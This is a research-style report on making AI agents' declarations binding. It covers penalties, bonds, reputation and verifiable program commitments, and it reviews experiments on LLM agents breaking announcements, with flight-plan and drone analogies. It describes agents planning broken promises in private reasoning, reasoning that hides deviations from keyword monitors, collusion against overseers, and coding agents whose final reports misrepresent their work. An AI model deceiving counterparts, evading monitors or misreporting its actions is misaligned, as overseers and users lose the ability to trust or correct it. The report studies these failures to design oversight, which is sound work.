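Suppose the rule penalises 30% of misleading declarations and 20% of honest ones. Lying then raises the chance of a penalty by only 10 percentage points, so deterring a gain of £2,000 requires a sanction of at least £20,000. At that level, an honest agent pays an average of £4,000 per declaration, twice what a liar would have gained. Few companies would choose to take part on those terms. A wider tolerance would spare more honest agents but let more liars through, so the rule needs better evidence about why an agent's actions differed from its declaration.

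The sanction S can't take more than the principal has, and software owns nothing, so the rule needs an identifiable principal who can pay. The gain G may also arise somewhere the regulator isn't looking. If the company profits through its batteries, a fine based on the vans' electricity bill could be far too small.

### What a binding declaration costs

A penalty severe enough to stop every deviation also stops the useful ones. Suppose that in one case out of five the agent learns something after its declaration that would make a change of plan worth 10 to its principal, and that the change would harm nobody else. The penalty keeps the agent on its old plan, so the principal loses an average of 10 × 1/5 = 2 per declaration. This loss is easy to overlook because no fine appears in the accounts. Binding the agent is worthwhile only if the recipients gain more than 2 on average from being able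 to rely on the declaration.

A moderate penalty can avoid the loss. In Aumann's game, an expected penalty of 3 is more than enough to deter a false announcement, which gains only 1. An agent that gains 10 by changing its plan for an honest reason would still be 7 better off after paying the penalty. If it does this in one case out of five, it pays an average of 0.6 per declaration, but somebody else receives that money, so society loses nothing.

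A penalty of 3 works because it is more than the agent would gain by lying and less than an honest change is worth. If lying were worth 12 and an honest change 10, any penalty large enough to deter the lie would also block the honest change. The rule would then have to distinguish the two by their causes, for example by excusing a deviation if the agent can prove that a charger failed. When a change harms others, the natural penalty is the amount of the harm, since the agent will then change its plan only if the benefit exceeds the harm.

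The deadline for revisions also matters. If the agent may revise freely until an hour before the action, and four fifths of the useful news arrives before then, the loss from binding it falls from 2 to 0.4 per declaration. This is a strong reason to make declarations binding late, provided recipients don't need to commit themselves earlier.

### Charging for errors

When a recipient only needs a good forecast, a rule can penalize the agent based on the size of the error and ignore its intentions. How the penalty is calculated then determines which forecast the agent has an incentive to give.

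Suppose the agent thinks the vans' demand is equally likely to be 20, 25, 30, 45 or 55 megawatts. The mean is 35 and the median, the middle value, is 30. The table shows the agent's expected charge for three possible declarations.

| Charge | Declares 30 | Declares 35 | Declares 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 × the square of the error in MW | £195 | **£170** | £270 |
| £1 per MW of error | **£11** | £12 | £14 |
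| £1 per MW overstated, £3 per MW understated | £27 | £24 | **£18** |

Under a quadratic charge, the agent does best to declare mean demand. The average charge equals the variance of demand, here 170, plus the square of the difference between the declaration and the mean. The agent can't change the variance at this stage, so it minimizes the average charge by making the difference zero.

An agent that is charged £1 for each megawatt of error, in either direction, minimises its expected charge by declaring the median of its forecast for demand. Raising the declaration by one megawatt costs the agent £1 if demand turns out to be lower and saves it £1 if demand turns out to be higher, so it stops raising the declaration when the two are equally likely.

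With unequal charges, the same reasoning leads the agent to declare a quantile of demand. If it pays u per megawatt understated and o per megawatt overstated, it declares the lowest level that demand will stay at or below with probability at least u/(u + o), which is 3/4 in the table. Demand stays at or below 30 with probability 0.6 and at or below 45 with probability 0.8, so the agent declares 45.

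A recipient should choose a penalty for forecast errors that encourages agents to report the statistic it needs. A grid operator adding up forecasts from hundreds of fleets needs means, because the sum of the means is the mean of the total, which isn't generally true of medians. An engineer worried about overloading one cable needs a high quantile. Any operator that scores power stations on forecast errors makes this choice, even if unintentionally. If a rule requires a "best estimate" without specifying how errors will be measured, the agent has to guess whether to report a mean, a median or some other quantile.

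Honest agents also pay these charges, an average of £170 under the quadratic one, although a fixed rebate could return the money without changing the incentive. The advantage of the charges is that nobody has to prove that an agent lied. But the argument depends on two assumptions that can both fail. The first is that the agent cares about the declaration only because of the charge, and the second is that the declaration doesn't affect what the agent does afterwards.

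The first fails if the declaration moves a price. Suppose the company's batteries earn an extra £10 for every additional megawatt of demand the market expects. If the agent overstates the mean by e megawatts, it gains 10e and pays an extra e² under the quadratic charge. It does best with e = 5, which gains £50 and costs £25. Doubling the charge halves the exaggeration to 2.5 megawatts, but no finite charge eliminates it. Under the absolute charge of £1 per megawatt, the agent would declare the maximum of 56. A recipient who knew about the £10 could correct for the 5 megawatts, but outsiders often won't know what else the principal owns.

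The second fails if the agent can change its action to match its declaration. Suppose it declares 35 megawatts and the vans turn out to need only 20. The quadratic charge would be £225. If the agent could waste 15 megawatts for £100, it would do so, and the meters would show a perfect forecast. This may be what others want if they have already planned around the 35, but it is harmful if the aim was to learn what the vans needed.

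An agent that chooses both what it declares and how much power it draws is even harder to control. It could declare 55 megawatts to raise the batteries' earnings, then draw that amount whether or not the vans need it. Because its draw would match its declaration, it would pay no error charge.

### Reputation and bonds

Fines need an authority that can investigate and collect. People who deal with each other repeatedly can manage without one. In his Nobel lecture, Aumann (2005) said that the theory of repeated games can explain trust, loyalty and revenge among entirely selfish players. In the joint project above, Susan gains 1 by slacking after promising to work hard. If Roberto then never trusts her again, she loses 1 in every later round, since both will get 6 instead of 7. If each round leads to another with probability d, the expected number of later rounds is d/(1 − d). Susan does at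 least as well by keeping her promise if that number is at least 1, which requires d to be at least 1/2.

Detection matters here, as it does for fines. If Roberto notices only one broken promise in four, the expected number of later rounds must be at least 4, which requires at least an 80% chance of another round each time.

Reputation also works only if a bad record follows whoever earned it. A principal that can replace a distrusted agent with an identical one under a new name loses nothing by lying, so the record should attach to the principal. Even then, an agent's past honesty is weak evidence once the principal has changed its model or instructions. Reputation is least useful against a single very profitable lie, because the gain may exceed everything the principal could earn from being trusted afterwards.

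With a bond, the principal deposits money in advance and loses it if the agent breaks its declaration. The bond must be as large as a fine would be, so a gain of £2,000 and a detection rate of one in twenty still require £40,000. Because the money is already deposited, bonds suit principals who are unknown, insolvent or abroad. However, honest principals must tie up the same amount, and small firms may not have it.

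A bond also needs a precise test for forfeiture, so bonds should work well for a strict limit such as the 56 megawatts but badly for a declared reason. The holder must have no interest in the result, because if the recipient kept forfeited bonds, it would have a reason to provoke or invent deviations.

### Commitments that others can verify

An agent could instead make it impossible to break its word. Thomas Schelling is the economist most closely associated with the idea that people can gain by giving up some of their options. According to the committee's background paper for the 2005 economics Nobel Prize, his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) turned attention to situations that mix common and conflicting interests. Commitment is powerful in such situations, but it can be harmful.

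Suppose two fleets share a cable and both want the early charging slot. The fleet that gets it receives 2 and the other receives 1, but if both charge at once they trip the supply and get nothing. Farrell and Rabin analyse the same payoffs using a couple who can't agree on an evening out. A fleet that irrevocably declares "we charge at six" leaves its rival to choose between 1 and 0, and so secures the 2. The declaration is true, but the fleet makes it for strategic advantage. A rule that made all declarations binding could start a race to declare first, and if both fleets committed at the same moment, both would get nothing. A coordinator can prevent this by allocating the slots itself, or by collecting everyone's declarations before any of them bind.

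Conditional commitments avoid some of these problems. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of a legal contract, which each side agrees to honour if the other does. Such a contract requires a court that can establish what happened and enforce it.

Software may not need the court to make a declaration believable. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) imagines that each player submits a program to a computer, which lets the programs read each other before it runs them. One program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself, and otherwise defects. If Susan and Roberto both submit it for their joint project, both work hard and get 7. If Susan submits anything else, Roberto's program slacks and she gets at most 6. Neither can gain by switching, so they cooperate even though they play only once and ordinary promises are worthless in this game.

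Tennenholtz also proves, more generally, that programs of this kind can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to punish it. Some of these outcomes are bad for almost everyone, so the ability to make such commitments doesn't ensure that agents will make good ones.

The method requires that the players agree on a programming language, that every program finish running, and that the computer run the program each player actually submitted. The identical-copy test is also brittle, since renaming a single variable would end the cooperation. Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) proposes a program that cooperates with a small fixed probability and otherwise does whatever the other program would do against it. Other programs search for a mathematical proof, up to a set length, that the opponent will cooperate, and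 defect if they find none. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues' *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) describes one that nobody can exploit and that cooperates with its own copy if the permitted proofs are long enough.

AI agents are rarely as easy to read as a ten-line program. Duclaux and colleagues call full transparency a strong assumption, since outsiders can often query a deployed model but can't inspect its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Even with the weights, nobody could read off what a large model will do. It is more practical for the agent to write a short program and hand control of the action to it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) found that the best language model they tested, given a strategy's code, correctly judged in up to 88% of cases whether the strategy would keep cooperating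 with a cooperative partner.

The charging agent could put its rule of charging only below £80 per megawatt-hour into such a program. Protected hardware of the kind Sato describes could prove that this program was in control. The chargers would also have to refuse commands from any other source, or the company could override the program.

Recipients could rely on a verifiable commitment without trusting the agent, but so could the agent's competitors. Duclaux and colleagues use cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as a model of AI agents colluding against the people who oversee them. In their experiments, the more the programs could learn about each other, the more cooperation they could sustain. A regulator that wants verifiable commitments without collusion may therefore have to let a coordinator read the programs while keeping them hidden from rival agents.

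## Do AI agents do what they announce?

Language models often don't do what they announce when nothing binds them to it. The evidence comes mainly from simple economic games in which AI agents publicly announce a move and then privately choose one. How often they break their announcements depends heavily on the situation, and the same model can keep every announcement in one game and break most of them in another.

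### When researchers write the announcement

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba in six games. Each model played as one player in a group of three to five. The prompt included the rules, what the model had "publicly announced", a summary of the other players' announcements and an instruction to maximise the model's own outcome. A model faced no penalty for deviating from its announcement. On average, the models deviated in 56.6% of scenarios, with rates from 29.4% for Alibaba's Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

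In one of the games, three agents fish in a shared lake. Each can catch up to five fish, but if they catch more than nine in total, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing. Suppose one agent has announced 2 and the other two have announced 4 each. If they all do what they announced, the lake collapses. If the first agent catches 1 instead, all three keep their catch. Shi and colleagues call this a win-win deviation, one of four classes of deviation defined by who would gain if everyone else did what they announced.

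| Class | Agent | Group | Example | How often models did it when they could |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Gains | No worse off | Announces 2 fish, catches 1 and saves the lake | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Gains | Loses | Announces 5 tokens for a shared pool, contributes none | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Doesn't gain | Gains | Announces 2 fish, catches none and saves the lake | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Doesn't gain | Doesn't gain | Announces 2 fish, catches 5 and destroys a lake that would have survived | 19.3% |

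The models took harmless gains almost twice as often as harmful ones. In the fishing example, a rule that punished every deviation from an announced action would have made the agent destroy the lake.

The main limit of these results is that the researchers wrote the announcements. They used every possible combination so that all the models faced the same opportunities, but this partly determines the deviation rate. In the game with the shared pool, each player can contribute 0 to 5 tokens and always earns most by contributing nothing. A player that ignored its announcement and contributed nothing would deviate from five of the six possible announcements, or 83%. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini deviated at exactly that rate, so they may have ignored the announcements.

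An agent may break announcements it writes itself more or less often than promises assigned to it. It can announce what it already means to do, which would lower the rate, or deliberately announce something false, which would raise it. Shi and colleagues argue that models that break assigned promises would probably break their own as well, but that doesn't follow from the assigned case.

The researchers also had another model read the reasoning behind 20,428 deviations. Half of the explanations never mentioned the announcement, 4% mentioned it but not the departure from it, and 30% acknowledged the change in neutral words such as "reconsidering". The remaining 16% openly described breaking a promise or reasoned about the announcement strategically. GPT-5-mini left out the announcement in 83% of its deviations, compared with 19% for the larger Qwen3-235B. The prompt asked only for brief reasoning,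 so an omission doesn't prove that the model had overlooked its announcement. But a monitor searching the reasoning for words like "lie" or "betray" would miss most broken promises.

### When agents write their own

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the main limit by letting the agents choose their announcements. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in groups of five. In each round, every agent privately wrote down a plan, saw the announcements of the agents before it, made its own, and then chose its action. Afterwards the agents saw what everyone had done and rated how much they trusted one another. Each group played ten rounds, and the researchers repeated this 20 times for each combination of model and game.

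The table shows how often agents deviated from their own announcements when all five ran on the same model.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering dinner when the group splits the bill | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| Going to a bar that is fun only if under half the group goes | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Fishing in a shared lake | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
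| Volunteering for a task that only one agent needs to do | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| Contributing to a shared pool | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Working on a project that rewards everyone for the lowest effort | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

No model was consistently honest or dishonest across scenarios, so a single honesty score for a model would be of little use for deciding whether to believe its declarations. Incentives explain part of the pattern. On the shared project, an agent that announces high effort wants to provide it if the others do too, and every model except Llama deviated least there. But incentives can't explain why GPT-5.2 and Claude behaved so differently in the dinner scenario.

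The results also show that how often models deviate from assigned announcements is a poor guide to how often they deviate from ones they choose. On the shared project, GPT-5 deviated from 83% of the announcements researchers assigned it, while GPT-5.2 deviated from 15.3% of its own. With the restaurant bill, the rate instead rose from 50% to 96.7%. The comparison is loose because the models differ and the GPT-5.2 experiment had repeated rounds.

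Most of these deviations appear to have been planned. Across all the groups in the table, about four fifths of the agents that broke an announcement had already written a different action in their private plan. For GPT-5.2 and Llama in the dinner game, the share was above 96%. In the volunteering game, however, GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5% of its deviations. There it seems to have changed its plan after seeing the other announcements. A penalty for false declarations is aimed at planned deviations, whereas a change of plan like this looks more like an honest agent responding to new information.

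Shi and colleagues caution that a private plan is itself text the model generated, and may not reflect what produced the action. Their prompt also included separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

Some agents became more honest with experience. In the dinner game, Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round, 6% in the second and between 12% and 28% after that. Their payoffs hardly changed, because they kept ordering the expensive dish and mostly stopped announcing the cheap one. In the shared-pool game, GPT-5.2's deviation rate fell from 97% to 5% while its contributions fell to almost nothing. Claude's deviation rate fell from 100% to 8%, and its agents contributed more over time. Even honesty without more cooperation would help a coordinator such as NESO, because it can plan around a selfish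 agent that declares its intentions accurately.

Experience didn't always make agents more likely to do what they announced. GPT-5.2 broke at least 90% of its dinner announcements in every round, and the share it broke in the volunteering game rose from 10% to 33%.

### Broken announcements that did no harm

The dinner game has the same structure as the prisoner's dilemma. If all five diners order the cheap dish, each gets a payoff of 3, and if they all order the expensive one, each gets 2. But the group splits the bill, so any diner gains 3.80 by switching to the expensive dish, whatever the others order.

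GPT-5.2 agents typically announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and earned 2.00. Llama agents did the reverse and earned 2.99, almost the best the group could achieve. The two models deviated from their announcements at nearly the same rate, so a rule that only counted deviations would have treated them alike.

Llama's habit had drawbacks. Its agents gave one another an average trust score of 1.07 out of 5 despite cooperating almost perfectly. In the bar game, they announced that they would go and then stayed at home, earning nothing, although two of the five could have gone and earned 10 each. Similarly, a fleet agent that always asks for more power than it needs doesn't overload any cable, but it reserves capacity it doesn't use. The direction of a deviation therefore matters as well as its size, and which direction is harmful depends on how recipients use the declaration.

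### Groups that mix models

In the dinner game, Llama agents did well when they played with each other but badly when they played with other models. A single Llama agent playing with four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 per round, while the others earned 2.37. With four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. These gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten.

Shi and colleagues attribute the gaps to differences in how the models interpreted the announcements. When the others announced the cheap dish, Llama tended to order it too, as if they had committed to it. GPT-5.2 and Claude treated announcements as non-binding and ordered the expensive dish whatever Llama announced. Llama did worse when it announced last, after seeing all the other announcements, because it trusted misleading ones. Its payoff among GPT-5.2 agents fell to 0.23.

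When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, both usually announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one in the first round. By the fourth, both announced the expensive dish and ordered it. Everyone earned 2.00 throughout.

It is hard to predict which agents will lose in a mixed group. When two Llama agents were grouped with three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents earned 4.38 and the GPT-5.2 agents about 1.53, whereas a lone Llama agent earned less than the rest of its group. The gaps also depend on the game, and they never exceeded 0.45 in the shared-pool game. Still, a declaration rule for agents from different companies should specify whether a declaration is a forecast or a promise, since the models may not agree on this by default. The researchers did not test whether telling the models which one it is would be enough.

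### Steadier is not the same as more honest

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, found that agents acted more consistently and earned higher payoffs when they could make non-binding announcements. They ran four small open-weight models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, in 19,200 pairs that each played ten rounds of a two-player game. The games ranged from the prisoner's dilemma to one in which the players' interests coincide. In half of the pairs, the agents exchanged one-sentence messages before each round. Agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Messages also raised average payoffs by 0.4 to 1.0 points per round, on a scale from 0 to 5.

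This doesn't contradict the results on broken announcements, because Lorè and colleagues measured whether agents repeated their actions, not whether they did what they announced. An agent that announces the cheap dish and orders the expensive one every night is perfectly consistent by that measure, and GPT-5.2 came close to this pattern.

Much of the improvement also came from two models, Qwen 2.5 and Granite 3.3, which without messages switched actions more than 90% of the time, even in a game where one action was always better. Messages cut switching by 83 percentage points for Qwen and 74 for Granite, but by only 15 for Gemma 2 and 8 for Falcon 3. In five of the 96 combinations of model, game and framing, messages made agents less steady. Part of the effect also had nothing to do with what the partner announced. When the researchers replayed Qwen's decisions with irrelevant text in place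 of the partner's message, its expected switching still fell by 7 points, compared with 13 for the real message.

If an agent's actions follow a stable pattern, a recipient with a long enough record of them could still predict what the agent will do and ignore its announcements. But the experiment would have to be repeated with larger models before it could support requiring those models to declare their actions in advance.

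### Reputation, penalties and contracts

None of these experiments penalised agents for failing to do what they announced, and Shi and colleagues list such penalties among the things still to test. Other researchers have tested similar mechanisms in games without announcements.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several mechanisms for getting agents to cooperate, across six models and four games like the prisoner's dilemma. On a scale from 0% (every agent looks after itself) to 100% (every agent cooperates), average payoffs reached 7% with no mechanism. They reached 23% to 32% when agents met new partners each round and could see those partners' recent history, 59% when the same agents played together repeatedly, and 70% when agents could hand their decision to a mediator whose rules they knew in advance. Contracts, which made agents pay one another depending on their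 actions, did best at 80%.

Reputation worked much worse than it should have in theory. The models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history, even though each game continued to another round with probability 0.8, which is enough to make cooperation worthwhile for a rational player. Giving the models more history, including how a partner's earlier partners had behaved, lowered the score from 32% to 23%. A public record of kept and broken declarations may therefore do little by itself if the recipients are AI agents that use it badly.

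Enforced commitments have had better results. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) simulated a bank with fifteen depositors, all running on the same model. The bank could survive if most of them left their money in, but withdrawals forced it to sell assets at a discount, which gave the remaining depositors a reason to leave. Across seven models, 77% of the banks failed. When depositors could form a coalition whose members promised to stay, only 26% failed. Members could leave only after giving notice, so the software in effect required them to declare withdrawals in advance and held their money until the notice expired.

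Participants didn't need to be paid to commit. Across all the financial settings that Fu and colleagues tested, 30% of participants committed early when a central player such as the bank paid them, compared with 57% and 60% under the two unpaid schemes. To work, commitments had to come before others began to protect themselves. But participants in the simulation couldn't break their commitments, so the results support execution gates rather than fines.

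The evidence on punishment is mixed. In a standard shared-pool experiment, where each person can contribute up to 20 tokens, people contribute about twelve more in the final round when they can punish one another. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that simulated agents contributed 0.25 to 2.32 tokens less with punishment allowed. Some agents punished the most generous contributor before they had any history to go on. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), which reviews such experiments, reports that in a market of 18 agents, a mediator that guaranteed both sides of a trade worked better than costly sanctions or a court. It also describes a simulation in which harsher punishments reduced crime.

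The earlier calculation of how large a fine must be assumes that whoever is fined responds to expected losses. These results suggest that an AI agent may not. But its principal probably would, and could change the agent's model or instructions in response to a fine. The experiments don't test this because their agents have no principals.

### Forgotten and impossible promises

Some of the newest models break promises in ordinary office work without any apparent motive. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) placed models in a simulated workplace chat. A colleague asked the assistant to do something once a condition held, such as booking a room when the agenda was final, and the assistant promised to do it. Other messages followed before the condition was met. When nobody had cancelled the request, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna failed to carry it out in 36% of runs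 and the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol in 17%. Some of GPT-6.1 Sol's failures occurred because the request left out text the model needed, and it asked for the text instead of acting.

GPT-6.1 Sol had a different weakness. It dropped its promise in 83% of runs when a colleague other than the one it had made the promise to told it not to bother. A one-paragraph policy on who may cancel a request almost eliminated these errors. GPT-6 Luna handled 49% of cases correctly with the policy alone, and 83% when it also kept a ledger of its open promises.

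Agents also promise things they cannot do. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models requests such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning" when the models had no tools and would not run again until the user sent another message. Four small open-weight models promised to do the task, or claimed they already had, in 45.9% of their replies. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4%. But when a reminder tool was available, every model sometimes made the promise without using the tool.

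A fine would be poorly suited to these failures, because an agent that forgets a promise hasn't weighed the penalty for breaking it. Checking declarations when they are made seems more promising. Whether an agent can do what it declares depends on its tools and when it runs, so software can often check this before anyone relies on the declaration. Tang and colleagues found that just telling the small models when they would run cut impossible promises nearly in half.

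### Do stated reasons drive the action?

An agent's statement of what it has decided seems much more reliable than its explanation of why. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, tested both in a poker simulator. When Claude Haiku 4.5 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-Reasoner marked their decisions with an explicit tag, their actions differed from those decisions in only 0.7% and 1.4% of cases, respectively. When software had to find the decisions in free text, the apparent mismatch rate was 22% to 26%, largely because the software misread them. The models' decisions followed from their reasoning less reliably than their actions followed from their decisions.

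These low rates are consistent with the broken announcements in the games. The poker decisions were conclusions of the agent's own reasoning, whereas the announcements were messages to players whose behaviour the agent might want to change. A declaration to an execution gate resembles the poker decisions, while one made to a rival resembles the announcements.

Researchers usually test stated reasoning by changing the question or the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. One common test adds a hint to the question. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises experiments from 2023 and 2025 in which models often followed the hint without mentioning it. Another test deletes a step from the reasoning. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), this rarely changed the answers of most of the 16 models tested, which suggests that many of the steps did not contribute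 to the answer. OpenAI's o4-mini was an exception, with 74% to 88% of its steps necessary on five of six tasks.

A model's reasoning can also mislead by omission. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes research that separates faithfulness from monitorability, because a model may state nothing false and still leave out the factor an overseer needs to know. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found cases where nobody could have predicted a model's action from its reasoning, even though the reasoning contained no incorrect cause.

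*Legibility is Not Interpretability* summarises 2025 research which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A long calculation that the agent has to write out is therefore better evidence than a justification it adds afterwards. The reasoning field in Sato's proposal could contain either. If the fleet agent gets its schedule from an optimisation program, for example, and then writes "the vans leave early" on the form, the schedule doesn't depend on that sentence being true.

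*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) reports that models expressed strong commitment to their instructions in every run, including the 3% to 6% in which they went on to break them. Asking agents to report their actions afterward is no substitute for advance declaration. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, examined 5,851 real sessions with coding agents and found that the agents' final reports covered only about one action in eleven. The further the work departed from the original plan, the more the report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. Anyone who checked a declaration against such a report would tend to miss the largest deviations, so declarations need to be checked against an independent log.

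A rule can therefore require the action to be declared in a fixed, machine-readable form and hold the principal to it, but it should give much less weight to the agent's stated reason. Approving an action because the agent gave an acceptable reason would be unwise. A reason is more useful if the company can test it by rerunning the agent, for example with later departure times to see whether it then charges later.

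## How do flight plans work for aircraft and drones?

Pilots have to keep to the actions they declare, but they don't have to give reasons for them. Suppose an airliner is due to leave Brussels for Athens at 10:00 and cruise at 37,000 feet. Before it can leave, the airline has to declare the flight to a coordinator, and a controller has to clear it.

### From plan to clearance

Under the European rules of the air (EUR-Lex, 2023), a flight plan gives the route, level, speed, timing and number of people on board. It also lists the aircraft's equipment, how long its fuel will last, and alternate airports in case it can't land at its destination.

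In Europe, the airline sends the plan to EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental organisation that acts as Network Manager. Croatia Control's *ENR 1.8 ICAO Regional supplementary procedures* (2025) lists only two addresses for such plans, those of processing units in Belgium and France. The Network Manager's system then sends the accepted plan to every control unit concerned, so the airline doesn't have to contact each country on the way.

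Before accepting the plan, the Network Manager checks its format, completeness and, as far as possible, accuracy. It can't check whether the airline means to fly the plan, so the rules make the airline responsible for ensuring, before the flight, that the plan "correctly reflects the operational intentions".

An accepted plan is still only a request. To fly it, the pilot needs a clearance, a controller's permission to proceed. According to *Air Traffic Management* (2016), published by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, controllers base clearances on the traffic they know about, and a clearance never authorises a pilot to break another rule. The clearance states the route, the level and the point up to which it is valid. That point should be the destination, Athens, but if control units further along the route haven't yet agreed to take the flight, the controller clears it only as far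 as agreement is reasonably assured. The pilot then reads the main items back, and the controller listens for mistakes.

From then on the aircraft must follow its current plan, including any changes that controllers have approved. Controllers can check whether it does. The SWIM Registry, a catalogue of European air traffic data services, describes software that compares an aircraft's track, height and speed with its predicted trajectory and its clearances. SESAR JU, the European partnership for air traffic research, describes a newer version that adds an alert for sideways deviation and tries to minimise false alarms. Most of the tracking data doesn't depend on the pilot's honesty. Radar can locate an aircraft even if its transponder is off, although controllers normally rely on the transponder for height.

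### Changing the plan

A pilot who wants a different level asks for it by radio, giving the new level and speed and any revised times. The controller either approves the change or replies "UNABLE", and should offer an alternative if circumstances warrant one. The old clearance stays in force until the controller approves a change. Before departure, an airline must inform the Network Manager of any delay over 15 minutes, and must amend or replace the plan of a controlled flight that is more than 30 minutes late.

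In an emergency, a pilot can depart from a clearance without permission. The American rule, eCFR's *§ 91.123 Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions*, also allows this when the onboard collision avoidance system orders a climb or descent. The pilot must notify controllers as soon as possible, and if they gave the flight priority, they can demand a detailed report within 48 hours. Under eCFR's *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, a pilot may break a rule only as far as the emergency requires, so one who invents an emergency can expect to have to account for it.

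### Filing one level and flying another

Flight plans mostly work because pilots and controllers both want to avoid collisions. A pilot who misled controllers about the aircraft's route would risk their own life. Controllers can also refuse a requested change and detect an unapproved one on radar. Requesting a change takes so little effort that an honest pilot has little reason to deviate without asking.

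Airlines and the Network Manager have different interests over delay and fuel. When too many flights want to use the same airspace, the Network Manager holds some of them on the ground. EUROCONTROL's *Flash Briefing Week 27* (2026) reports that these restrictions delayed 21% of flights in the week from 29 June. The average works out at about 16 minutes per delayed flight. An airline could avoid the wait by filing a plan that passes below the congested airspace and having the pilot ask to climb into it once airborne.

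In *Why flight plan adherence matters*, Pring (2025) cites a EUROCONTROL estimate that in June and July 2025 an average of 1,918 flights a day, roughly one European flight in twenty, left their planned level and entered restricted airspace for reasons other than weather. The estimate doesn't show how many pilots planned this when they filed, and some surely just found a better level on the way. But Pring, who works for the air navigation providers' trade body, wants the Network Manager to reject plans that seem to prepare for a later change of level, such as a Boeing 737 filed at 12,000 feet. The aviation authority BCAA warned in *Adherence to Filed Flight Plans in European Airspace* (2019) that pilots can have strong incentives to change route or altitude to recover delays or save costs.

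A pilot who does this breaks no rule, because a controller approves the climb. Pring explains that controllers like to be helpful and want to avoid long discussions over the radio. But controllers in the airspace the aircraft enters must make room for it at short notice, while the capacity reserved for it in the planned airspace goes unused. ATC Network's *FABEC Campaign Targets Flight Plan Adherence to Unlock Capacity* calls this "ghost demand". Managers who expect more unplanned flights may then accept fewer flights on the following days. EUROCONTROL estimates that delays across the network would fall by 5–10% if pilots deviated from their plans only because of weather.

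So far, the response to deviations from filed flight plans has been persuasion. A group of central European air navigation providers campaigned from June to October 2026 for airlines and controllers to stick to the plans. An execution gate for AI agents could have the same weakness if it approved each change based on local conditions. Every deviation would be authorised, but the declarations would still be a poor guide for anyone planning further ahead.

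### Boxes of airspace for drones

Controllers could not talk to thousands of delivery drones by radio, so the equivalent system for drones is automated. It has no central controller. Drone operators use competing service providers, whose computers exchange plans under a common standard, ASTM's *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021).

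The operator declares an "operational intent", which consists of one or more blocks of airspace, each with a start and end time. A parcel delivery might use a chain of overlapping boxes along the route, with the drone due in the first from 14:00 to 14:02 and the second from 14:01 to 14:04. A drone inspecting a bridge might instead reserve one large box for half an hour.

The operator's service provider first checks a shared directory for other providers with plans nearby, then gets the details directly from them and checks for conflicts. Two plans conflict if their boxes share even a single point while their time windows overlap. Regulators decide which flights have priority and whether flights of equal priority may overlap. If they may not, the flight planned first keeps its airspace and the later one must change its plan. Once there is no forbidden conflict, the plan can become "accepted",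 and the operator activates it for the flight.

During the flight, the provider compares the drone's position reports with its boxes. If the drone leaves the boxes, or stops reporting for too long, the plan becomes "nonconforming". The provider must then add blocks of airspace showing where the drone may be going, and it notifies other providers with flights nearby. Those providers can request the drone's position data only when it isn't flying as planned. A drone that remains outside its boxes for too long becomes "contingent", and its plan can't return to normal.

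The standard requires operators to build their plans so that the drone is inside them for at least 95% of its flight time, as quoted in *A Method of Compliance for Achieving Target Collision Risk in UTM Operations* (Xue, Kuo and colleagues, 2024). On a 20-minute flight, that allows a minute outside. The paper points out that this requirement isn't enough to calculate collision risk, since the drone could spend that minute a metre beyond the edge or far away. It proposes a further requirement on how the drone's positions are distributed around its plan, and finds that providers should consider leaving buffers between boxes.

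An operator can also satisfy the 95% rule by reserving more airspace than it needs, since a drone will almost never leave boxes that are twice as wide as necessary. ASTM intends operators to use the minimum size consistent with safety and warns that larger boxes could make the airspace less efficient, but it says this in a part of the standard that contains no requirements. The standard also sets no rules on fair access, and only requires providers to log information that could inform such rules later.

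Evidence that a drone has deviated from its plan is also weaker than for airliners, because it comes from the drone itself or from a method that the operator runs with the regulator's approval. This evidence can detect a drone blown off course, and a chronic pattern of deviations triggers a warning to the operator. But it might not expose an operator that falsified its position data.

### First come, first served

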